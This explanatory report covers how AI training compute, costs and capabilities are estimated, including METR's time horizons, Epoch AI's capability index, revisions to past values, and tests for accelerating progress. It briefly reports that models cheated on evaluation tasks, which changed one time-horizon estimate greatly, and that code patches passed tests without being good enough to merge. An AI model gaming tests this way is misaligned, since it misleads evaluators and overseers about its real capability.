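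DeepSeek published more about R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding the two stages together counts every FLOP equally, so the compute total rises by only a fifth despite the large gain in score.

Reinforcement learning also makes both formulas less accurate. Generating the attempts that the model is trained on takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and an analyst who counts only the tokens in the training text misses this compute. The hardware formula includes it, but chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text, so a utilisation figure from pre-training makes the estimate too high. These errors were small while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. By 2025 its compute was growing tenfold every three to five months,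 fast enough to go from 10% of pre-training compute to 100% in that time.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Official compute counts typically include only the student's training, although the student could not have learned so much without the teacher. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one.

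Developers also use existing models to generate training material, called synthetic data. Generating it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case. The AI Act counts this computation, while President Biden's executive order did not. Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates, so its figure could differ from the one a developer reports to the Commission even if both are correct.

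Uncounted work also distorts the trend if it grows faster than the counted total. Suppose it rose from 5% to 50% of the counted total over two years. The true annual growth factor would then be about 1.2 times the published one, so published growth of 5× a year would mean true growth of about 6×.

An older dispute is whether the trend should include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind systems that used most of their training compute to generate data by playing Go. Epoch AI treated them as outliers. Frontier training compute grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to May 2024 if they are excluded, and 3.3× if they are included. Excluding them made sense when such training was rare, but language models now increasingly rely on a similar process.

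### Four meanings of cost

Training cost is the easiest figure to derive once the chip-hours are known. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million H100-hours would have cost about $62 million. DeepSeek did the same calculation for V3 and got $5.6 million. Many people took this as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

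Company spending includes those experiments, failed runs and the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's spending of $10 billion a quarter therefore doesn't reveal the cost of training one model.

Price per token, the third measure, depends on competition and profit margins as well as technology. Analysts usually compare the cheapest models that reach a fixed benchmark score, so that a drop in price doesn't just reflect a worse model. Using this method, Epoch AI finds that prices fall by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

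Price per completed task is closest to what a user pays for:

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Imagine an older model that charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs $0.40. A newer model charges $2 per million tokens but reasons at length, uses 150,000 tokens and succeeds three times in four. Each completed task again costs $0.40, although the price per token has fallen by 80%. (The formula assumes that the user can recognise a failure at no cost, which in real work is often untrue.)

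Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens. They found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 5 to 10× a year, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range or below it. For open-weight models alone, and with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the price fell about 3× a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

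Counting tokens explains only part of the difference. *The Price of Progress* has almost ten times as many models per benchmark and covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the earlier work starts in late 2022 or 2023 and may include unusually steep price falls from when the technology was new. For forecasting what a fixed capability will cost, 5 to 10× is the safer assumption because it reflects the total cost. Neither range shows what the best models cost to use. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent benchmark progress came from models that cost more to run.

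Total bills can rise even faster. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Some work has no price per completed task yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How analysts check the estimates

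Erben and colleagues suggest checking developers' declarations by comparing the results of the two formulas. A company that understated its chip-hours would also have to understate its parameters or tokens by a matching amount to keep the results consistent. This check works best for a regulator who can demand all the inputs. Outsiders often have to infer one input from another, which makes the two results agree automatically.

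Agreement between separate sources is more convincing. The UN panel puts the American share of known AI computing power at 75%. That would be too high if its source had missed many Chinese clusters, but the customs data give a similar figure of 72%. The two figures cover different periods, and both may miss smuggled chips, but their closeness suggests that missing clusters did not distort the share much.

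Another check is whether a growth rate would have predicted the training compute of later models. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and applied growth of 4× and 5× a year. For GPT-4 this gave 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, on either side of the estimated 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra it gave 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, compared with an estimated 5 × 10^25.

That result is less impressive than it looks because the data behind the 4–5× rate included those two models. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got rates between 3.2× and 6.9×, depending on which models it counted. With those rates, a forecaster in 2020 would have predicted between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. The estimate falls inside that range, but the range spans a factor of more than eight, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no compute figure to check the estimate against.

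Spending forecasts can be tested more strictly because listed companies publish audited accounts. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection.

Published error ranges can be tested when the true figures are later disclosed. Epoch AI gives a central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each type of chip, so about nine in ten of the sales figures that chipmakers later disclose should fall between those percentiles. Compute estimates for closed models can rarely be tested this way, because developers seldom disclose the true figure. Without it, nobody can tell whether a factor of 30 is too wide or too narrow an error range for a "speculative" estimate.

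## Measuring capability when tests reach their ceiling

Anyone who can use a model can test its capability, even if the developer keeps its training compute secret. But tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, a scale with no upper limit. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. Both methods require people to keep producing tasks that the newest models fail.

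### From human times to a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which proposed the measure, used the first set of 170 tasks. METR introduced a set of 228 in January 2026.

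Each model then attempts each task several times. In a March note on its statistical model, METR (2026) gave eight attempts as typical, though its procedure for new models specifies six. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining parameter, h, is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

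t_q = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and β is 1. Its 80% horizon is 4 × 0.25, or 1 hour, and the model should succeed on about 20% of 16-hour tasks. With a β of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

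METR treats the human times as exact, though they are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, so the ratios between horizons, which determine the doubling time, don't change.

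An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The curve also assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could affect the trend as well as the estimates for individual models. On the new tasks, METR put GPT-4o, from May 2024, at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at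 about an hour. Much of that growth was between 5 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder, so a doubling time that starts in 2024 may exaggerate how fast models were improving.

### Too few long tasks

To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person more than 16 hours, so a model with a 30-hour horizon would usually pass almost all of them.

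A simplified case shows how unstable this makes the result. Suppose the estimate rested on five tasks of 20 hours each, with β equal to 1. A model that solved two of them would have a horizon of about 13 hours, and a model that solved three would have 30 hours. If it solved all five, no finite horizon would fit. The other 223 tasks help METR estimate the slope of the curve, but they provide little information about where a very strong model starts to fail. Running each of the five tasks six times doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate would still rest on only five tasks.

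The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest have estimated times. Adding long tasks does narrow the confidence intervals. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

How evaluators score cheating can affect a time horizon estimate even more than the number of tasks does. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours when it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The choice would hardly matter if there were many attempts without cheating at similar tasks, but it can change the result greatly when there are only a handful of long tasks. The highest figure is more than 24 times the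 lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months, so none of the three is much use as an estimate of the model's capability level.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* correctly argues that METR needs tasks lasting from 16 hours to five days, but timing people on such tasks is expensive. Three successful attempts at each of 30 five-day tasks would take 450 working days, not counting failed attempts. The essay also objects that METR doesn't test models with Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools most customers use. This objection is weaker, because METR lists both among the set-ups it chooses from, and its February progress report (METR, 2026) links to a note on measuring time horizons with them.

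### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a similar curve, but puts a benchmark's difficulty in place of human time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Epoch AI illustrates it with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

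| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

At the current pace of 14 points a year, the best models would take less than a year to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on one like WeirdML. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well but reach their ceiling sooner.

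Epoch AI's index can outlast individual benchmarks because benchmarks overlap, meaning that some models are tested on more than one. For example, an old benchmark might have a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on it, which puts A at 120. Model B scores 80%, which puts B at about 134. B also scores 20% on a new benchmark with the same slope, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be about 148. Model C gets almost everything right on the old benchmark, which reveals little about how capable it is, but it scores 70% on the new one. That puts C at about 156, or 36 points above A, although A never took the new benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together rather than one after another, but it still relies on the overlap to compare models that took different benchmarks.

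An error in one model's score can distort the estimates for the other models and benchmarks linked to it. Suppose B had seen some of the old benchmark's questions in training and scored 90% instead of 80%. The estimates of B's capability, the new benchmark's difficulty and C's capability would all rise by 8 points, even if C's scores were accurate. That is about seven months of progress at the current pace. Real models have many scores, which reduces the effect of a single inflated one, but the best models have usually been tested on fewer of the older benchmarks, so much of the comparison depends on a few models in the middle.

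Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described the index, then based on nearly 40 benchmarks, as "saturation-proof". This is too strong, because the index still works when some benchmarks reach their ceiling but not when nearly all of them do. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A future model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no ECI, leaving officials without a number when they most wanted one.

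A single score also hides differences between skills. If one model is better at mathematics and another at long office tasks, their ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch AI includes. Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of the ECI were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees.

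Epoch AI called the method behind the index an early attempt. It developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded the work and has models in the index.

### The new ECI method

Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model for fitting the index on 4 November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, write that the new approach gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces many sets of values that are plausible given the benchmark scores. Epoch AI draws at least 4,000 sets, publishes each model's average across them as its ECI, and gives a 90% interval that leaves out the highest and lowest 5%.

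The benefit is clearest when two models are close. Before the change, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, but a reader can't tell from that how likely it is that o3 was the stronger model. With the new method, an analyst can compare the two models within each set of values. If o3 came out ahead in 3,800 of 4,000 sets, the probability that it was stronger would be 95%.

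Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still fix the scale, with their scores set 20 points apart. Neither model has an uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two. If new benchmarks made the underlying gap between the two anchors 10% wider, Epoch AI would have to rescale it to 20 points, and every other gap would shrink in proportion. A trend of 14 points a year would become 12.7, even though no other model's results had changed.

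Tim H (2026) soon criticized the new method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objecting to its treatment of perfect scores. Under the formula, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%, so Epoch AI replaces such a score with 99.9% before fitting the index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would imply 22 points. A model's other scores should pull the estimate back, so the effect on its ECI is probably much smaller than 11 points. But the strongest models, which determine the trend, tend to have the most scores of 100%.

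### Why past values change

When past values in a series are revised, how a reader should respond depends on the cause. New data can improve on a value that was the best available at the time. A corrected error replaces a value that was never right, so any conclusion that relied on it needs checking. A new method, such as Epoch AI's Bayesian fit, can change a value even when the old data and arithmetic were sound.

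METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, revised earlier estimates mainly because of new data. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. It removed or changed tasks mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat. The table shows the estimates for some of the models, in minutes, before and after the revision.

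| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models themselves did not improve between the two versions, but the estimates for old models fell and those for recent ones rose, which made the fitted trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about 10× a year to 17×.

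METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but METR points out that this is weak reassurance because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks stayed the same. METR also switched to different testing software, which made little difference on the new tasks. o3's estimate was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

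METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For its longest trend, which starts in 2019, METR therefore reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because both estimates use the same values for those three early models.

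The correction of 3 March 2026, by contrast, fixed a mistake METR had made in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when data are scarce. The correction cut the values of recent models by up to 20%. Recent models probably changed most because they have the fewest tasks near their limits, and the penalty has more influence where there is less data.

By then, other people had used the faulty values. In a blog post in *AGI Progress Journal*, akimakimov compared a horizon of 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, apparently the figure from before the correction, with 394 minutes for GPT-5.2. The models came out 56 days apart, so akimakimov calculated a doubling time of 49 days and suggested that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough. With the corrected 720 minutes for Opus 4.6 and the same value for GPT-5.2, the doubling time would be 64 days. Even that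 may be wrong, because the correction could have lowered GPT-5.2's value too. A sound recalculation would need both figures from after 3 March.

The test itself can also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after an audit fixed errors in 42% of the problems (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Some of those errors may not have affected any scores, but a wrong answer key puts the ceiling below 100%. If the key is wrong on five of 50 problems, a perfect model scores 90%. Readers may think the model still has something to learn, and its score will rise ten points when the key is corrected.

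At first, Epoch AI had corrected scores for only some notable models, with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Pro models to follow. Anyone charting progress that summer had to leave models out or mix original and corrected scores. The UN panel's report appeared a few weeks after the correction. If its 19% came from the original problems and its 88% from the corrected set, the rise reflects the correction as well as real progress.

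### What happens when vintages are mixed

A vintage is one dated version of a series. METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5 show how badly a calculation can go wrong when it mixes two of them. OpenAI released the models 113 days apart, and the doubling time between them is

T = 113 × ln 2 / ln(GPT-5's horizon / o3's horizon)

| Source of the values | o3 (minutes) | GPT-5 (minutes) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
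| Both from the original series | 94 | 138 | 204 days |
| Both from Time Horizon 1.1 | 121 | 214 | 137 days |
| Old value for o3, new value for GPT-5 | 94 | 214 | 95 days |
| New value for o3, old value for GPT-5 | 121 | 138 | 596 days |

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the first two rows disagree, though each at least measures something real. The 95-day figure in the third row includes METR's change of tasks as if it were progress by OpenAI. In the fourth row, the change of tasks offsets most of the progress, which gives 596 days.

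In August 2026, even a careful reader of METR's own page could have taken one number from the text and another from the chart without noticing that they came from different versions of the estimates. The page's answers to common questions still gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the original estimate, although METR had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

Some models have only an old estimate, such as Grok 4, which METR gave a time horizon of 109 minutes on the original tasks and did not re-estimate in January. Economists often link an old series to a new one through items that appear in both. Scaling Grok 4's value by the change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate gives 117 minutes, while using o3's change gives 140 and using GPT-5's gives 169. This range is too wide to justify a single figure, so it is better to leave Grok 4 out of the new trend, or to show the range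 and label it as an estimate.

### What a change log should contain

METR's entry for 3 March 2026 reads, in full, "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." It includes a date and a cause, which is more than many publishers provide, but omits which models changed and by how much. The announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 is much better. METR put the old and new values side by side, counted the tasks added and removed, tested the effect of the new software separately, and published the data for both versions.

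| What to record | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Date of the change, and a version number on the chart and in the data | Mixing two values for the same model |
| Cause: new data, a corrected error or a new method | Treating a change of tasks as an admission of error, or the reverse |
| Old and new values for every model affected | Repeating a conclusion that relied on the old value |
| Models that were not re-estimated | Assuming that the whole series is comparable |
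| Effect on the growth rate as well as on the levels | Missing a change like the one from 109 days to 89 |
| A permanent copy of each earlier version | Being unable to check what an official saw when making a decision |

The permanent copy matters most to governments. Suppose that in December 2025 a minister set a deadline based on METR's 109-day doubling time. An auditor who looked only at the series from January 2026 would find 89 days and might conclude that the minister had ignored the evidence.

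### Where the two series stand

The ECI's rate of 14 points a year covers the period since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Models that don't reason before answering have gained only 6 points a year. The model-by-model values that Epoch AI published with that rate predate the Bayesian change, so they should not be combined with scores copied from the index after the change. As of 17 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores.

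Developers now calculate their own versions. OpenAI's version shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This figure covers a different period from Epoch AI's estimate and may use different benchmarks, so it is not good evidence that progress has sped up since that estimate. The same caution applies to Anthropic's version, which METR used in its assessment of the company.

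While METR was developing tasks long enough to test the newest models, other people estimated those models' time horizons from the ECI. According to Naam, 80,000 Hours founder Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates usually treat a five-point rise in the ECI as a doubling of the time horizon. Analysts derived this rule from models that METR could still measure, and nobody has tested whether it holds for stronger ones.

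Using the new task set in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But models did worse than people on a test of judgment in which METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the result. METR had seen a similar gap in programming, where many code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software benchmark, would not have been good enough to merge into the real project.

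The November results start a new vintage because the tasks are new. Adding them to the Time Horizon 1.1 series would repeat the mistake in the o3 example, probably on a larger scale, since the tasks have changed more this time. To estimate growth across the change, METR or someone else has to run older models on the new tasks. That gets harder every year because developers keep withdrawing those models, as the missing values for 19 of the 33 models in January showed.

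## Detecting that a published figure no longer holds

Publishers announce some revisions, as METR did in January 2026, but a figure usually goes out of date without an announcement. The easiest way to notice this is to divide the figure's age, counted from the date of its data, by the quantity's doubling time. A result of 0.5 means the true level is probably about 1.4 times the published one, and a result of 1 means it is probably twice as high.

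This check takes a minute, needs no new data and catches levels that nobody has updated. It can't catch a wrong growth rate, because it assumes the published rate is correct. It also flags some figures that are still good enough for their purpose, such as the old estimate that puts GPT-4 above the EU's threshold. A high result is therefore a reason to look for newer data, but not to discard the figure.

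### Comparing new models with the forecast

An analyst can test a published growth rate by comparing the forecast it implies with new models. This requires a prediction interval, the range in which the next model should fall. The confidence interval for the growth rate is not enough, because it leaves out how far individual models scatter around the trend.

Epoch AI publishes a weekly 90% prediction interval, up to January 2027, for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, repeated the fit on 500 resampled versions of the index, and allowed for the usual scatter around the line. For 13 August 2026, the trend line gives 164.5 and the interval runs from 161.2 to 169.9. The record on that date was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. That is two points below the trend line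 but within the interval, so the trend still held.

The same table shows that this check is slow. If no later model had beaten Fable 5, its score would have fallen below the interval on 17 September, 100 days after its release. If growth had instead doubled to 28 points a year on 9 June, a typical record-setting model would not have risen above the interval until mid-November. By then the interval was no longer usable, because Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method on 4 November.

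Analysts also can't tell whether a model outside the interval is a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend until they have results from later models.

### How long a real change can stay hidden

Suppose the published doubling time for AI's time horizon is seven months, and the true one shortens to four. The old trend adds 1/7 of a doubling each month and the new one adds 1/4, so the gap between them grows by

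1/4 − 1/7 = 0.107 doublings a month

If models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings (a factor of about 1.5), an analyst who waits for a model two standard deviations above the old trend needs one that is 1.2 doublings above it. The new trend takes 1.2/0.107, or about 11 months, to rise that far above the old one. Time horizons are by then 2.3 times what the old trend predicted. Even so, any one model has only about a 50% chance of triggering an alarm at that point, since scatter may put it below the new trend.

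Averaging several models helps. The average of n models has a standard deviation of 0.6/√n, so if developers release n models at the same time, the delay in months is

t = 11.2/√n

Model releases are normally spread over time, and models released soon after the change are still close to the old trend. The last two rows of the table account for this by averaging over every model released since the change.

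| Models the analyst averages | Months until the average is two standard deviations out |
|---|---|
| One model | 11 |
| Two released together | 8 |
| Four released together | 6 |
| All since the change, at one a month | 8 |
| All since the change, at two a month | 6 |

Real delays are likely to be longer, because the calculation assumes that the old trend is known exactly and that models are independent. Independence is doubtful when one developer releases several versions of the same model. The last two rows also assume that the analyst knows when the change began.

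Frequent checking also produces false alarms. Even when the trend hasn't changed, about 4.6% of models fall more than two standard deviations above or below it, so an analyst who checks one new model a month has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a threshold of about 2.9 standard deviations, and detecting a change from a single model then takes 16 months instead of 11.

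METR's own series took about this long to settle. Its March 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the faster rate, one doubling every three to five months, was based on only six data points. Ten months after the paper, METR's update with more models supported the faster rate. The essay puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, between METR's figures for 2024–25 and for 2025 alone.

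Readers who replied to the essay noticed that the series for 80% success looked different. Progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, then return to its earlier slope after o3. Someone who followed only that series could have concluded that the acceleration was already over.

### Fitting the trend with and without a break

With enough models, an analyst can test for a structural break directly, by checking whether two lines that meet at a break date fit the series better than a single line. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* does this for the 17 models that set an ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tries 5,000 break dates and finds that 8 April 2024 gives the best fit. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

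Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalise the extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this, and a lower score is better. The single line scored 48.8 and the two lines scored 43.6, which makes the two lines about 13.5 times better supported. Statisticians usually correct the AIC for small samples, and with 17 points the correction would cut that ratio to about four. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples.

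There probably was an acceleration, but its date and size are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3× to 3.1×.

This test can distinguish a change of pace from one unusually good model, which the forecast check can't. It is poor at finding recent changes because a line fitted to only two or three points at the edge of the period is unreliable. For that reason, Epoch AI didn't look for a break in the first or last tenth of the period. The method also assumes that growth changed suddenly, and Epoch AI didn't compare its two lines with a smooth curve.

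Epoch AI made that comparison in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, measured how well each curve predicted the models of the following six months, then added one more model and repeated this. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the current growth rate can't be determined from the data.

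On the fourth measure, an index based on the benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so this test might miss a break.

### How fast a detector would react

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, tests how soon a method like this would detect an acceleration. Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow two, four or eight times as fast. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. They then calculated an index from the scores alone, fitted two lines to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by a set factor.

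At a realistic level of noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. A larger acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

The delay of two to three months is much shorter than the 11 months in the worked example, partly because the simulated models stay closer to their trend. The paper's example setting for scatter is 0.05 units on its own scale, or about 0.27 doublings by its conversion to time horizons, compared with 0.6 in the worked example. Officials can expect the shorter delay only if real models stay as close to their trend as the simulated ones.

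The method is fast but raises many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a real acceleration occurs in 20 of 100 periods and the method catches every one. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so three in five alarms would be wrong. The paper recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

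A simple cut-off can miss real changes as well as flag false ones. On the real data, the method put a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. The rule required a factor of 2, so it would have narrowly missed the acceleration that Epoch AI now reports.

### Epoch AI's two accounts of the ECI

Epoch AI has published two descriptions of how the ECI sped up. One uses lines that have to meet at the break. The other uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and allows a jump between them.

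| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 8 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster growth | 15 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Start of the faster growth | April 2024 | September 2024 |
| Newest models in the data | December 2025 | August 2026 |

The growth rates from the separate lines are consistent with the joined-line analysis. That analysis gives 90% intervals of 6 to 11 points for the slower period and 13 to 18 for the faster one, and each separate line's rate falls within the interval for its period.

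Most of the difference in dates comes from requiring the lines to meet. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line starts about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. Joined lines can't show a jump, so the faster growth has to start earlier to reach the same scores. If we extend the two separate lines backwards, they cross 0.6 years earlier (4.7/(14.2 − 6.4)), around February 2024, which is well inside the joined-line interval for the break.

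The cause is less settled. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* argues that reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration, because the faster trend began around February or March 2024 and several models without built-in reasoning were already on it. Epoch AI's scores give this some support. The highest score for a non-reasoning model rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, or about one point a year. It then rose about 11 points a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The figure of 6 points a year is an average over these two periods.

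The weakness in this evidence is that the 90% interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide. If its true score was near the lower end, scores did grow during the year that appears flat. The dispute hardly matters for a forecast, since both analyses put recent growth at 14 or 15 points a year. It matters more for deciding whether to expect another jump when developers next find a new training method.

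### A threshold that depends on a break

Anthropic uses this kind of test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Anthropic meets it when capabilities grow, or seem about to grow, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause.

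METR's estimate of 1.9× for Anthropic's models doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the 2× threshold, because the confidence interval includes 2×. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1× to 2.9× across METR's alternative analysis choices, and 1.4× when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

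The estimate also rose with new models. Zvi notes that Anthropic's estimate in September was 1.5× or more. An official who checked in September would have had a weaker case for action, though much of the acceleration had already happened.

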